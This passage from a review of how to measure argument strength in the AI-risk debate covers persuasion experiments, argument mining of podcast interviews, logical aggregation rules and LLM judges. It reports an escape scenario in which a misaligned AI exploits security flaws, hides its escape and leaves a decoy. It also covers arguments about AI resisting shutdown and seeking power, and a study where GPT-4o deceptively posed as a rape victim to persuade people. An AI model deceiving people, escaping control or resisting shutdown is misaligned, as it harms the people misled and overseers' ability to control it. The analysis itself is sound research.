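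Debates allow a more detailed comparison because raters can score several qualities separately. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, had the model Llama 3.1 405B compete in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the speakers were, and scored both sides on 11 dimensions. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 contestants. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on most matters of substance, including evidence and originality.

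Raters also scored the model as equal on convincingness, so good presentation did not automatically make it more convincing. But raters' opinions tended to shift toward the side they picked as the winner. Either the better arguments changed their minds, or they picked that side because it had already persuaded them. The model dates from 2024, so the debates are a poor guide to how well current models argue.

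### Identical arguments, different effects

How much people change their minds also depends on who they think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino explains that people see little point in arguing with something whose opinions they think are fixed.

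*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that people who knew or suspected an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. These people were taking part in or watching debates, whereas Tomaino's participants were chatting about everyday preferences. In both cases, people's beliefs about the author affected how they responded, although those beliefs have no bearing on whether the premises support the conclusion.

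Persuasive effect also depends on the reader. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. An argument about AI risk could therefore score higher just because researchers tested it on people who trust AI more.

### Polls and a lecture on AI risk

Two small studies have measured how arguments about AI risk change people's minds. The first began with *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. One item is the "second species" argument that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. The list also includes counterarguments, such as that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not dominate them.

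While writing the list, its authors polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Respondents first estimated the probability that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

In the first round, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimates, probably because the page also listed counterarguments. Of the 40 respondents who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same.

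Even the way people entered their estimates affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button to choose a range. Estimates made with the slider moved much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who used the buttons gave lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because two of the buttons covered less than 1% and 1–5%.

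The pollsters also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates of the risk, but respondents rated it the third most compelling of the 11 arguments, perhaps because they found it compelling as an argument about music. The argument from expert opinion, that typical experts often put the risk at between 0.4% and 5%, was the worst at raising estimates. Respondents had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. People who learn that experts are less worried than they are can sensibly lower their estimates, so a drop in belief doesn't show that the argument is weak.

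The pollsters describe their work as small and scrappy and did not check it carefully for errors. If they divided the main round evenly, only about 45 people saw each argument, so the exact ranking means little. The effects of the counterarguments and the slider are more useful because they show how easily the method can change the result.

The second study took place at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment,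 if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people chose the same range both times, but 29 of the 35 who changed their answer raised it.

Newcomers to the topic changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The argument may be weak and experts may recognize that, or most of the experts may not have changed their estimates because they already knew the argument and had taken it into account, whatever its strength. The experts started with estimates similar to the newcomers', so there is no sign that the argument had persuaded them earlier.

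The audience was also highly unrepresentative, since its members had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median answer was 40–60%, while the median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5% on a similar question. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both questionnaires, and the study had no comparison group. Soares wrote the talk and co-wrote the study of its effects with Kestin.

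The AI experts in Field's study barely changed their opinions after reading a short text, while many of the newcomers at Harvard changed theirs after an hour of talk and discussion. The two studies differ in audience, format, length and content, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the quality of the arguments.

### When strong arguments do persuade more

Persuasion may still be related to strength. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2015 meta-analysis, as evidence that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. That research supports using belief change as a score only if the researchers judged strength separately from persuasiveness.

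Their experiments also contain some evidence for this view. Arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes, which the averages hide. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. It may be easy to make someone partly believe a false theory, but harder to convince them completely. Truth also had an advantage when participants wrote practice social media posts. Chatbots that argued against the theories had a large effect on what people were willing to share, while chatbots that promoted them had little. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

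The AI risk polls offer a weaker hint. The arguments the pollsters considered worst were roughly the least effective at raising respondents' estimates. But each argument had few respondents, and the pollsters' opinions are not an independent standard of strength.

### Laboratory and real-world persuasion

Several writers doubt that AI persuades people nearly as well outside experiments as in them. The best evidence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly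 persuasive conversation, which had an effect about ten times as large.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found hardly any. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads and still did worse than the polls predicted, though this is weak evidence because so many things affect an election. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the hard part is getting people's attention, which participants in experiments have already agreed to give.

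Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also judges AI to be less persuasive than a typical professional in the real world, but mentions an important exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on ChangeMyView, and these comments seem to have changed more minds than 98% of human users did. The AI had posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counselor, among others. Its success is therefore better evidence of what persuades strangers than of how good its arguments were.

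These doubts should reassure people who worry about elections more than people who judge arguments about AI risk. A policy analyst who reads two long briefs has already given them the attention that campaigns struggle to get, and in that respect is more like a participant in an experiment than like a voter who ignores a text message. Expertise may help, but probably not enough. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

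Belief change is no better a measure of strength when real-world persuasion is low, because an excellent argument that nobody reads changes no minds. Belief change also depends on when it is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level they could no longer detect, though the arguments were no weaker.

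### Using belief change as evidence

Belief change is the right measure when the question is how a text affects an audience. A campaigner who wants to know which of two briefs is more likely to persuade a committee should test both on people similar to its members, at the length and in the format the committee will see. This measures effectiveness, the rhetorical dimension of argument quality. An evaluator can also use the result to identify texts that are likely to sway readers whether or not their arguments are strong.

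Learning about an argument's strength from persuasion data would require a different test. The same model could argue for and against a claim, such as that AI systems will seek power, at equal length and to similar readers. If each case moved readers 12 points toward its side, either shift alone would be almost no evidence about the claim. A large difference between the shifts would be more informative, but it could still come from the readers' starting opinions or from the model being more willing to argue one side.

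It would also help to see which changes in belief survive a good reply. After the conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims of the first. In the first experiment, people who had come to believe a theory more ended up believing it less than they had at the start. In the fourth, where people on both sides received corrections, those who had come to doubt a theory continued to doubt it. The corrections therefore separated good arguments from bad ones much better than the initial changes in belief did. But the second chatbot could look up which claims were false, or at least had been trained on the answers. For a contested claim about AI risk, someone would have to judge the strength of the reply too.

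## Breaking a debate into premises and objections

To judge a reply to an argument about AI risk, an evaluator has to know which claim the reply attacks and how much of the argument depends on that claim. Articles and interviews rarely make this clear. Argument mining software is designed to show this by mapping a text's premises, conclusions and objections. An evaluator or an LLM judge can then score the parts one at a time.

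### From text to map

Language models often lose track of the structure when they try to map a whole argument at once. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the model a series of narrow tasks instead. The researchers tested it on 42 textbook arguments, averaging about 330 characters each, and compared its maps with diagrams by the textbook's author.

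The system first lists the claims in the text that play a part in the argument. It can also merge claims that make the same point and rewrite them so that each makes sense alone, such as by replacing "it" with "the AI system". At this stage it may miss a claim or mistake an aside for a premise. The usual measure of accuracy is F1, which combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either share is low. The system scored 0.76, and some of its mismatches were harmless, such as merging two sentences that the textbook treated separately.

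Online comments are messier than textbook examples. In *LLMs for Argument Mining*, Guida, Otmakhova and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could tell if a comment used a given argument. The test covered over 2,000 comments on six topics, including abortion and marijuana, with a list of common arguments for each topic. A small model that the researchers had trained on the task did best, with an F1 of 0.76. The best model without that training scored 0.73, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.44.

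The models were worse at finding the exact passage that made the argument. The best score was 0.54 on a 0-to-1 scale of shared wording. The measure understates their ability, because two passages can express the same argument in different words. One such pair scored 0.08.

When a comment used emotional language, the models often found arguments that weren't there. They also did worse on long comments and had trouble telling a hint from an explicit statement. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better. But software that uses a list of known arguments cannot find an argument that isn't on the list.

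Once Pirozelli and colleagues' system has its claims, it picks out the main conclusion. It did this correctly for 92.5% of the textbook arguments, but failed when the author had left the conclusion unstated. It would therefore struggle with an article that lists alarming AI incidents and lets readers draw their own conclusion.

The system then works backward from the main conclusion. It looks for claims that support or attack that conclusion, then for claims that support or attack those, and so on until no claims are left. It got 81% of the links right, counting only arguments where its map and the textbook's shared at least two claims. A wrong link can turn an objection into a supporting reason, or attach it to a claim it doesn't affect. Guida and colleagues found that telling support from attack was easier for models than finding the arguments.

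A good map also shows whether premises are linked or convergent. Linked premises, like the six steps of Carlsmith's argument, support a conclusion only in combination. Convergent premises are independent reasons, so the conclusion may still hold if one of them fails. An evaluator who mistakes linked premises for convergent ones will underestimate how much a good objection weakens the argument.

Many premises are never stated in the text. For example, one argument is that a capable system will resist shutdown because it cannot finish its task if it is switched off. This argument needs a further premise, perhaps that capable systems do whatever helps them finish their tasks. Thorstad's bank-robbery comparison attacks this premise, so software that leaves it out hides the weakest part of the argument. Software that adds the premise has to word it strongly enough to support the conclusion, but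 not so strongly that one counterexample refutes it.

Objections also come in two kinds. A rebuttal denies one of the claims in an argument, while an undercut accepts the premise but attacks the inference. If someone argues, "The lawn is wet, so it rained," replying that the lawn is dry is a rebuttal, and replying that the sprinkler ran overnight is an undercut. The reply that developers could train systems to accept shutdown is a rebuttal, because it denies that capable systems will resist. Thorstad's bank example is an undercut until someone writes down the missing premise, and then it becomes a direct attack on that premise.

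Two human raters scored how well the system handled missing premises, undercuts and groupings of premises, and the average scores were between 2.85 and 2.90 out of 3. But only eight of the arguments contained undercuts, and all the texts were far shorter than a typical essay on AI risk.

Early mistakes also cause errors in later steps. Pirozelli and colleagues ran a basic version of their system on student essays, where it had to match human-marked passages exactly. Its F1 score for links between claims was 0.004. When they supplied the correct passages, the score rose to 0.23, well below the 0.56 of an earlier system that had to find the passages itself. On summaries of medical trials, which are shorter, supplying the passages raised the score from 0.21 to 0.52. The exact-match rule means the first score in each pair understates the system's ability, but a system cannot link claims it has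 not found. The maps also varied considerably from run to run, so an evaluator should generate several before relying on one.

### Mapping the AI risk debate

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to map arguments about AI from 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with well-known people on both sides of the AI risk debate. GPT-4.1 split each transcript by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately summarized what each guest had said about AI, and GPT-4.1 merged their summaries. The three models then used the same process to turn the summaries into chains of reasoning. The final dataset has 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts.

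The models sorted premises into five types. Factual premises are about how things are or were, forecasts are about what will happen, and causal premises are about what leads to what. Definitional premises give the meaning of a term, and moral premises describe something as good or bad. A "factual" premise may well be false, since the label only means that the speaker asserts it without explaining it.

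The models also marked each premise as explicit if the speaker stated it, or implicit if the conclusion needed it but the speaker left it out. About 96% of the chains had at least one implicit premise. To find these, the models assumed that the speaker was being coherent, so when a guest made a leap in logic, they supplied the missing premises. Anyone who scores the resulting map may therefore be scoring a better argument than the guest gave.

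All three models agreed at least 75% of the time on each task, and human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation. This is reassuring, but a reviewer who finds a chain reasonable may not notice a missing premise or a different chain that would fit the interview just as well.

One chain belongs to Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent AI optimist. He concludes that existential-risk arguments about uncontrollable superintelligence are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern. He claims that these arguments have no testable content, and the chain defines claims without testable hypotheses as unfalsifiable speculation. He also claims that the arguments contradict themselves, and the implicit premise is that this makes them scientifically unsound. He treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as extraordinary and highly improbable.

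Another implicit premise in Andreessen's chain is that existential-risk arguments are unfounded speculation, which is almost the same as the conclusion. This is fine as an intermediate step from the earlier premises, but a scorer who counted it as a separate reason would be using the conclusion to support itself.

Truong and colleagues compare this chain with one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These six premises in his chain are all explicit:

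1. Developers train AI systems on computers that are connected to the internet.
2. An AI that becomes aware of its environment, can decompile code and can find security flaws will be able to reach the internet directly.
3. Security systems have human and technical weaknesses that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit.
4. Such an AI will prefer exploiting them to asking people to copy it, because asking is slow and might alert them.
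5. On a less controlled group of computers, it can improve itself unobserved until it is smart enough to kill everyone.
6. A superintelligent AI that wants to change the world will hide its escape and leave a decoy behind.

He concludes that a sufficiently intelligent, misaligned AI will be able to deceive its operators, escape and pursue its goals without human control.

The comparison found four disagreements between the two men and traced them to two underlying questions, whether existential-risk arguments have any testable content and whether they are coherent. The disagreement over whether AI might destroy humanity follows from the second question. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about which claims count as evidence as well as about what will happen.

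Describing a scenario in detail does not test it, though the comparison calls Yudkowsky's scenario testable because it is specific. Some of the scenario's premises are much easier to test than others. The hacking incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are evidence for the second and third premises, but they provide little evidence about the fifth, which nobody could test safely. The map also shows that Yudkowsky's conclusion is only about misaligned AI. Someone could accept his whole argument and still doubt that developers will build misaligned systems, which is a separate step in Carlsmith's argument.

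### Where the disagreement starts

Truong and colleagues compared 26 optimistic chains about existential risk with 43 pessimistic ones. Of the 1,118 possible pairs, 1,072 contained a real disagreement. For each of these, the researchers used the models to look for the earliest conflict, the one that did not depend on any other.

| Type of premise | Share of earliest conflicts | Share expected from how common the type is |
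|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

The causal disagreements were often about whether people design AI or it emerges from a process they don't fully control. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that developers can control AI systems through design and that safety will improve gradually, as it did with jet engines. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible, partly because AI systems come from training processes that nobody understands well. Field's survey of experts used a very different method and found much the same split, between "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" clusters.

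Mapping LeCun's argument also shows a possible weak point. One premise is that intelligence does not inherently lead to a desire for domination, and an implicit premise is that "doomer" scenarios assume it does. Instrumental convergence does not assume this, because it treats power only as a means, so LeCun's point does not answer it. But the models supplied the implicit premise, so an evaluator would need to check the interview before criticizing him for it.

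The exact percentages in the table deserve little weight. The 1,072 disagreements come from only 69 chains, and each pessimistic chain appears in up to 26 of them, so one unusual speaker can affect many results. The labels are also debatable. The models labeled the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy factual, although nobody has tried to control a superintelligence and the dispute could just as well be causal.

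The near absence of moral disagreement is even harder to interpret. More than 90% of the moral premises were implicit, meaning the models wrote them. When a model fills in a speaker's unstated values, it will tend to include the premise that human extinction is bad. Moral premises also tend to come late in a chain, since people describe an outcome before judging it, so a method that identifies the earliest conflict may miss moral disagreement.

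The method can find moral disagreements, however. When Truong and colleagues compared the founder of an AI companion company with a neuroscientist who prefers human company, all three conflicts were about values. So the result for existential risk probably reflects a real pattern in what podcast guests argue about, but it doesn't show that the two sides share the same values. The dispute over Carlsmith's final step, for example, is moral.

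Knowing where a disagreement starts can help people decide what to do about it. Truong and colleagues think research could directly answer a few of the causal questions, such as how well regulation works. For others, such as whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous, they expect evidence to help little, and they suggest planning for several possible answers.

### Checking the premises

Truong and colleagues did not assess whether the premises were true. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) assessed the truth of premises in reviewers' criticisms of papers submitted to AI conferences. They called a criticism misinformed if it was wrong or relied on a false premise, and a question misinformed if the paper already answered it. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours checking reviews of 40 papers and found that 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

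For criticisms that came with reasons, a language model first had to reconstruct all the premises, stated and unstated. Simply asking it to do so mostly failed, so Ryu and colleagues added two checks:

1. The model translates the premises and conclusion into formal logic, and a separate program tests whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the reasoning is circular, the model has to try again.
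2. The model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether they still represent the original criticism. If they don't, it starts over with an explanation of what went wrong.

The process stops after at most ten attempts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the conclusion followed from the premises in every reconstruction, and human raters gave the reconstructions an average of 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) extends this approach to arguments of any kind.

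Passing the logic test is weak evidence that an argument is strong, because adding a single premise can make any argument valid. The shutdown argument becomes valid with the premise "If a switched-off system cannot finish its task, a capable system will resist shutdown." The whole dispute is then about whether to accept that premise, which a judge still has to decide. The test helps by making the premise explicit.

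The graduate students then rated each premise from 1 to 5, and eight language models did the same. The models agreed only moderately with the students about which review points were misinformed, with F1 scores mostly between 0.4 and 0.5 and kappas mostly between 0.3 and 0.4. The students did not always agree with each other either, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in the typical group.

Models agreed more with the students when judging individual premises than when judging whole criticisms. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, kappa was 0.12 for whole criticisms and 0.39 for individual premises. This supports breaking arguments into parts before scoring them. It also fits the fact that the students had often disagreed with each other about criticisms that mixed true and false premises.

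Combining the premise ratings into a verdict on the whole criticism is harder. Ryu and colleagues mainly used a strict rule that one false premise makes the whole criticism misinformed. The criticisms had about four premises each, so a judge that rates each premise correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, has about a 19% chance of misjudging at least one premise in a criticism. The rule also ignores how central each premise is, so a minor factual error counts as much as one that invalidates the criticism.

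These reviews were easier to judge than the AI risk debate because the students could usually check the paper, whereas nobody can look up whether developers will be able to control a superintelligence. The models did worst on criticisms that came without reasons. Their F1 scores on these were 0.24 at best and 0 for two models, partly because many such criticisms were value judgments. Much of the AI risk debate resembles these criticisms. Models may do better when they can see the other side's answer. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 for criticisms with reasons rose from 0.40 to 0.49 when it could read the authors' replies.

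### Combining the scores

Computer scientists have proposed several rules for combining the scores of each argument on a map into one score for the main claim. A widely used rule is Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD). *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used it to test language models.

Under QuAD, every argument starts with a base score b between 0 and 1, which is how acceptable it seems before anyone has supported or attacked it. Attackers with scores a₁, a₂ and so on reduce it to

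v₋ = b × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

Supporters with scores s₁, s₂ and so on raise it to

v₊ = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

An argument with only attackers gets v₋, one with only supporters gets v₊, and one with both gets the average of the two. An argument with neither keeps its base score. The calculation starts with these arguments and works up to the main claim, so an attack that someone has answered well lowers its target's score less.

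For example, take the claim that capable AI systems will resist shutdown, with a base score of 0.5. Its one supporter, that a switched-off system cannot finish its task, scores 0.4. Its one attacker, that developers could train systems to accept shutdown, scores 0.6. Then

v₋ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

v₊ = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7

and the claim's final score is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45. The attacker is a little stronger than the supporter, so the claim ends up slightly below where it started.

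Because of the averaging, even a worthless argument can change a claim's score. With only its supporter, the claim would score 0.7. If someone adds an attacker that scores 0, v₋ is 0.5 and the final score falls to 0.6. Similarly, if the claim had only the 0.6 attacker, adding a supporter that scores 0 would raise the final score from 0.2 to 0.35. A variant called DF-QuAD, for "discontinuity-free", was meant to remove such jumps.

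Sanayei and colleagues tested whether language models rank arguments in the same order as QuAD. They used 19 short online debates and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. QuAD used the full map of each debate, while the models received only a list of the arguments and had to work out the connections.

The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is like Pearson's but uses ranks instead of scores. With simple instructions, four models from 2024 averaged 0.11 on both sets of debates. With worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, they reached 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. The instructions that helped models find the right links also generally improved their rankings.

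The models did better on the play's final act, which has 11 arguments, than on the other two acts, which have more than 30 each. Their performance also depended on the order of the arguments. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing how they were connected, one model's best correlation on the online debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34, and its correlation on the play under the same instructions fell from 0.35 to 0.17. A model with this weakness might score a policy brief differently if its author rearranged the paragraphs.

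The models could have judged the arguments well and still agreed poorly with QuAD. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so QuAD's ranking depended entirely on which arguments supported or attacked which others. A brilliant argument and a silly one got the same score if they had the same position in that network. The models had instructions to consider logical strength as well as the connections, so a model that ranked the silly argument lower would have agreed less with QuAD. The experiment is better evidence of how well models follow the structure of a debate than of how well they recognize good reasons.

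### Why the combined score is not a probability

A score of 0.45 looks like a 45% chance that the claim is true. But a small change to the map or to the assumptions can move it a long way:

| Change to the example | Final score |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.45 |
| Someone rewords the supporting argument and adds it again | 0.51 |
| Someone adds a second attacker, also with a score of 0.6 | 0.39 |
| The base score is 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 0.30 |
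| The base score is 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.60 |

The reworded supporting argument gives no new reason to believe the claim, yet it raises the score above one half. QuAD treats every argument as a separate reason, but arguments about AI risk often overlap. Ten articles about the same hacking incident, for example, are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Merging duplicates helps, but many arguments overlap only in part, such as when they rely on the same assumption about how AI systems learn. Counting each argument separately also gives people an incentive to submit many near-copies.

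The second attacker might be a good objection that nobody has thought of yet, or one that the mining software missed. A map of podcast interviews contains only what the guests happened to say, so the absence of an objection from the map is weak evidence that none exists.

The choice of base score matters most in this example. A base score of 0.5 assumes that the claim is as likely as not before any arguments are counted, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Someone who thinks a claim is extraordinary, as Andreessen does of human extinction, would start much lower. Readers can therefore agree about every argument on the map and still get very different scores.

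Better inputs would not solve the problem either, because QuAD does not combine them according to the rules of probability. Suppose the supporter alone should raise someone's probability for the claim from 50% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the attacker alone should lower it from 50% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 1/4. If the two are independent, the odds after hearing both are 7 to 12, or a probability of about 37%. QuAD instead averages 70% and 20%, which gives 45%.

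The difference is much larger for linked premises. If each of Carlsmith's six steps has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Entering the steps into QuAD as six separate supporters, each with a score of 0.8, would give a final score of 0.99997. It would be easy to make this mistake with the chains from *Why They Disagree*, because a plus sign in them can mean that a conclusion needs both premises or that either one is enough.

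People who need a probability have to estimate it directly, and a map can help by showing which step an objection applies to and whether the conclusion can hold without that step. Carlsmith's fourth step is that some misaligned agents will seek power in high-impact ways. If an objection convinces someone to lower the probability of that step from 80% to 40%, the probability of all six steps being true falls from 26% to 13%. Evaluators still have to judge the evidence themselves to estimate the probability of each step.

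## Producing the score

Rules such as QuAD combine scores but don't produce them, so an evaluator still needs a way to score each argument on its own. A language model can do this by applying a rubric, by comparing arguments two at a time, or by learning from human ratings. Evaluators can also combine several judges.

### A language model with a rubric

Prompting an LLM judge with a rubric is the easiest method to set up, because it needs human ratings only to check the results. The judge usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Scores vary from run to run, so evaluators often average several.

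A model can write out its reasoning and still reason carelessly. Cooper and colleagues print the full answer in which Claude Opus 4 scored the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9 for strength. The model called the first premise "grammatically descriptive", which is why the critique fails, but then claimed that the premise contains a hidden moral claim and gave the high score anyway. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

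Longer reasoning is a less dependable remedy. Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before they answer. In the 2025 models that Cooper and colleagues tested, this mode sometimes improved the scores and sometimes worsened them, usually by a small amount. Their best guess is that developers train this ability mainly on math and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

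Running LMCA at the maximum length and reasoning effort, as Epoch AI does, would also be expensive for someone with thousands of comments to score. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used only 324 of the 747 critiques when it reran the Qwen model that needed a higher response limit.

Another common failure is that scores bunch together at a few values. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.3-70B rated how negative campaign ads were on a scale from 1 to 9, most of its scores were 1 or 8. Bunched scores can still put texts in roughly the right order, but they distort the distances between them. A judge that bunches its scores might give an 8 both to a critique that refutes half of a position and to one that refutes nearly all of it.

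Licht and colleagues tested a partial remedy that uses the way language models produce text. Before it writes a digit, a model assigns a probability to every digit it could write. Most software keeps only the digit that comes out. The alternative is to multiply each digit by its probability and add up the results:

score = P(1) × 1 + P(2) × 2 + … + P(9) × 9

Suppose a model gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 10%. The text's score is 3.6 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 6.5. Another text whose most likely digit is 6 might get 5.7, so the method separates texts that would otherwise tie.

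Weighting digits by their probability helps little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one digit, which is why Llama-3.3-70B's scores stayed bunched together. Commercial models also tend to limit access to the probabilities. GPT-4o provides them for only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts, at least one of the nine digits was missing from that list.

### Comparing arguments in pairs

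People are often more consistent when they say which of two texts is better than when they give each a number. Pairwise comparison applies this idea to language models. The evaluator shows the model two arguments, asks which is better, and repeats this for many pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, then turns the wins and losses into scores. It gives each argument i a positive number s_i such that

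P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Take three arguments, A, B and C, whose numbers are 8, 2 and 1:

- A beats B with probability 8/(8 + 2) = 80%.
- A beats C with probability 8/(8 + 1), or about 89%.
- B beats C with probability 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%.

Only the ratios matter, so 80, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. In practice the evaluator knows only the comparison results, so software finds the numbers that make those results most likely. If A and B were the only arguments and A won eight of their ten comparisons, A's number would be four times B's. Statisticians call these numbers strengths, but the numbers reflect only how often the judge prefers an argument, whatever the reason.

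The scores are also relative, so one of five worthless critiques will still score highest. An evaluator can't compare scores from two separate batches of critiques unless some comparisons link the batches. The model assumes that a single scale explains all the results. Suppose a judge prefers A to B for its logic, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its evidence. If those are the only results, all three arguments get the same score, and the scores don't show the judge's reasons.

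The main burden is the number of comparisons. Ten arguments make 45 pairs, but a hundred make 4,950. Because language models can favor a text based on whether it comes first or second, careful evaluators ask about each pair in both orders, which doubles the work. They can reduce it by comparing only a sample of the pairs.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, by Ocampo and colleagues, tested this method on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study used 1,271 arguments from an online debate portal, most of them a few sentences long, and grouped them into 13,952 pairs, so each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons. Each model judged every pair three times, answering "A", "B" or "Tie", and the researchers kept the majority answer. They compared the results with the judgments of crowd workers, so the study shows how well models match ordinary readers,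 not experts.

Llama-70B with worked examples in its prompt did best. Its Bradley–Terry scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.473 with the crowd's and a Spearman correlation of 0.477. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values, was 0.327. Always choosing the first argument would have given a Pearson correlation of about 0.10, so the model's rankings contained information about the crowd's preferences.

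The reported kappa of 0.493 is harder to interpret because random answers scored about 0.29 and always choosing the first argument scored about 0.43, although Cohen's kappa should be about 0 in both cases. Llama-70B agreed with the crowd on 53% of pairs, while always choosing the first argument would have matched the crowd on 47%. If the model gave each answer about as often as the crowd did, the usual formula would give a kappa of roughly 0.2.

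Ocampo and colleagues asked separately which argument was logically, rhetorically and dialectically stronger. Llama-70B's Pearson correlations with the crowd were almost identical for the three questions, between 0.469 and 0.476. The researchers take this to mean that the dimensions were about equally difficult. But the prompts differed by only one word, so a model that largely ignored that word could have produced the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that a model might judge logic by how confident an argument sounds.

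They also report that answers varied little, with different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, but that figure counts only pairs for which a model gave all three possible answers in three runs. The figure comes from Mistral-22B, which gave the same answer every time for only 35% of pairs. Llama-70B with worked examples never changed its answer. The much smaller Mistral-7B was just as consistent with the same kind of prompt, but its scores were nearly useless, with a correlation of just 0.08 with the crowd's.

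Pairwise comparison may suit language models less well than it suits people. Licht and colleagues compared it with probability-weighted single scores, giving the models five worked examples with each method. The figures below are Spearman correlations with human rankings for Qwen-2.5-72B.

| What the model measured | Single scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.87 | 0.84 |
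| Negativity of campaign ads | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding in congressional hearings | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Single scores did at least as well with far less work. But fear and negativity are usually visible in a text's wording, while the strength of a critique depends on whether it refutes something, so the result needs testing on arguments about AI risk before anyone relies on it there.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

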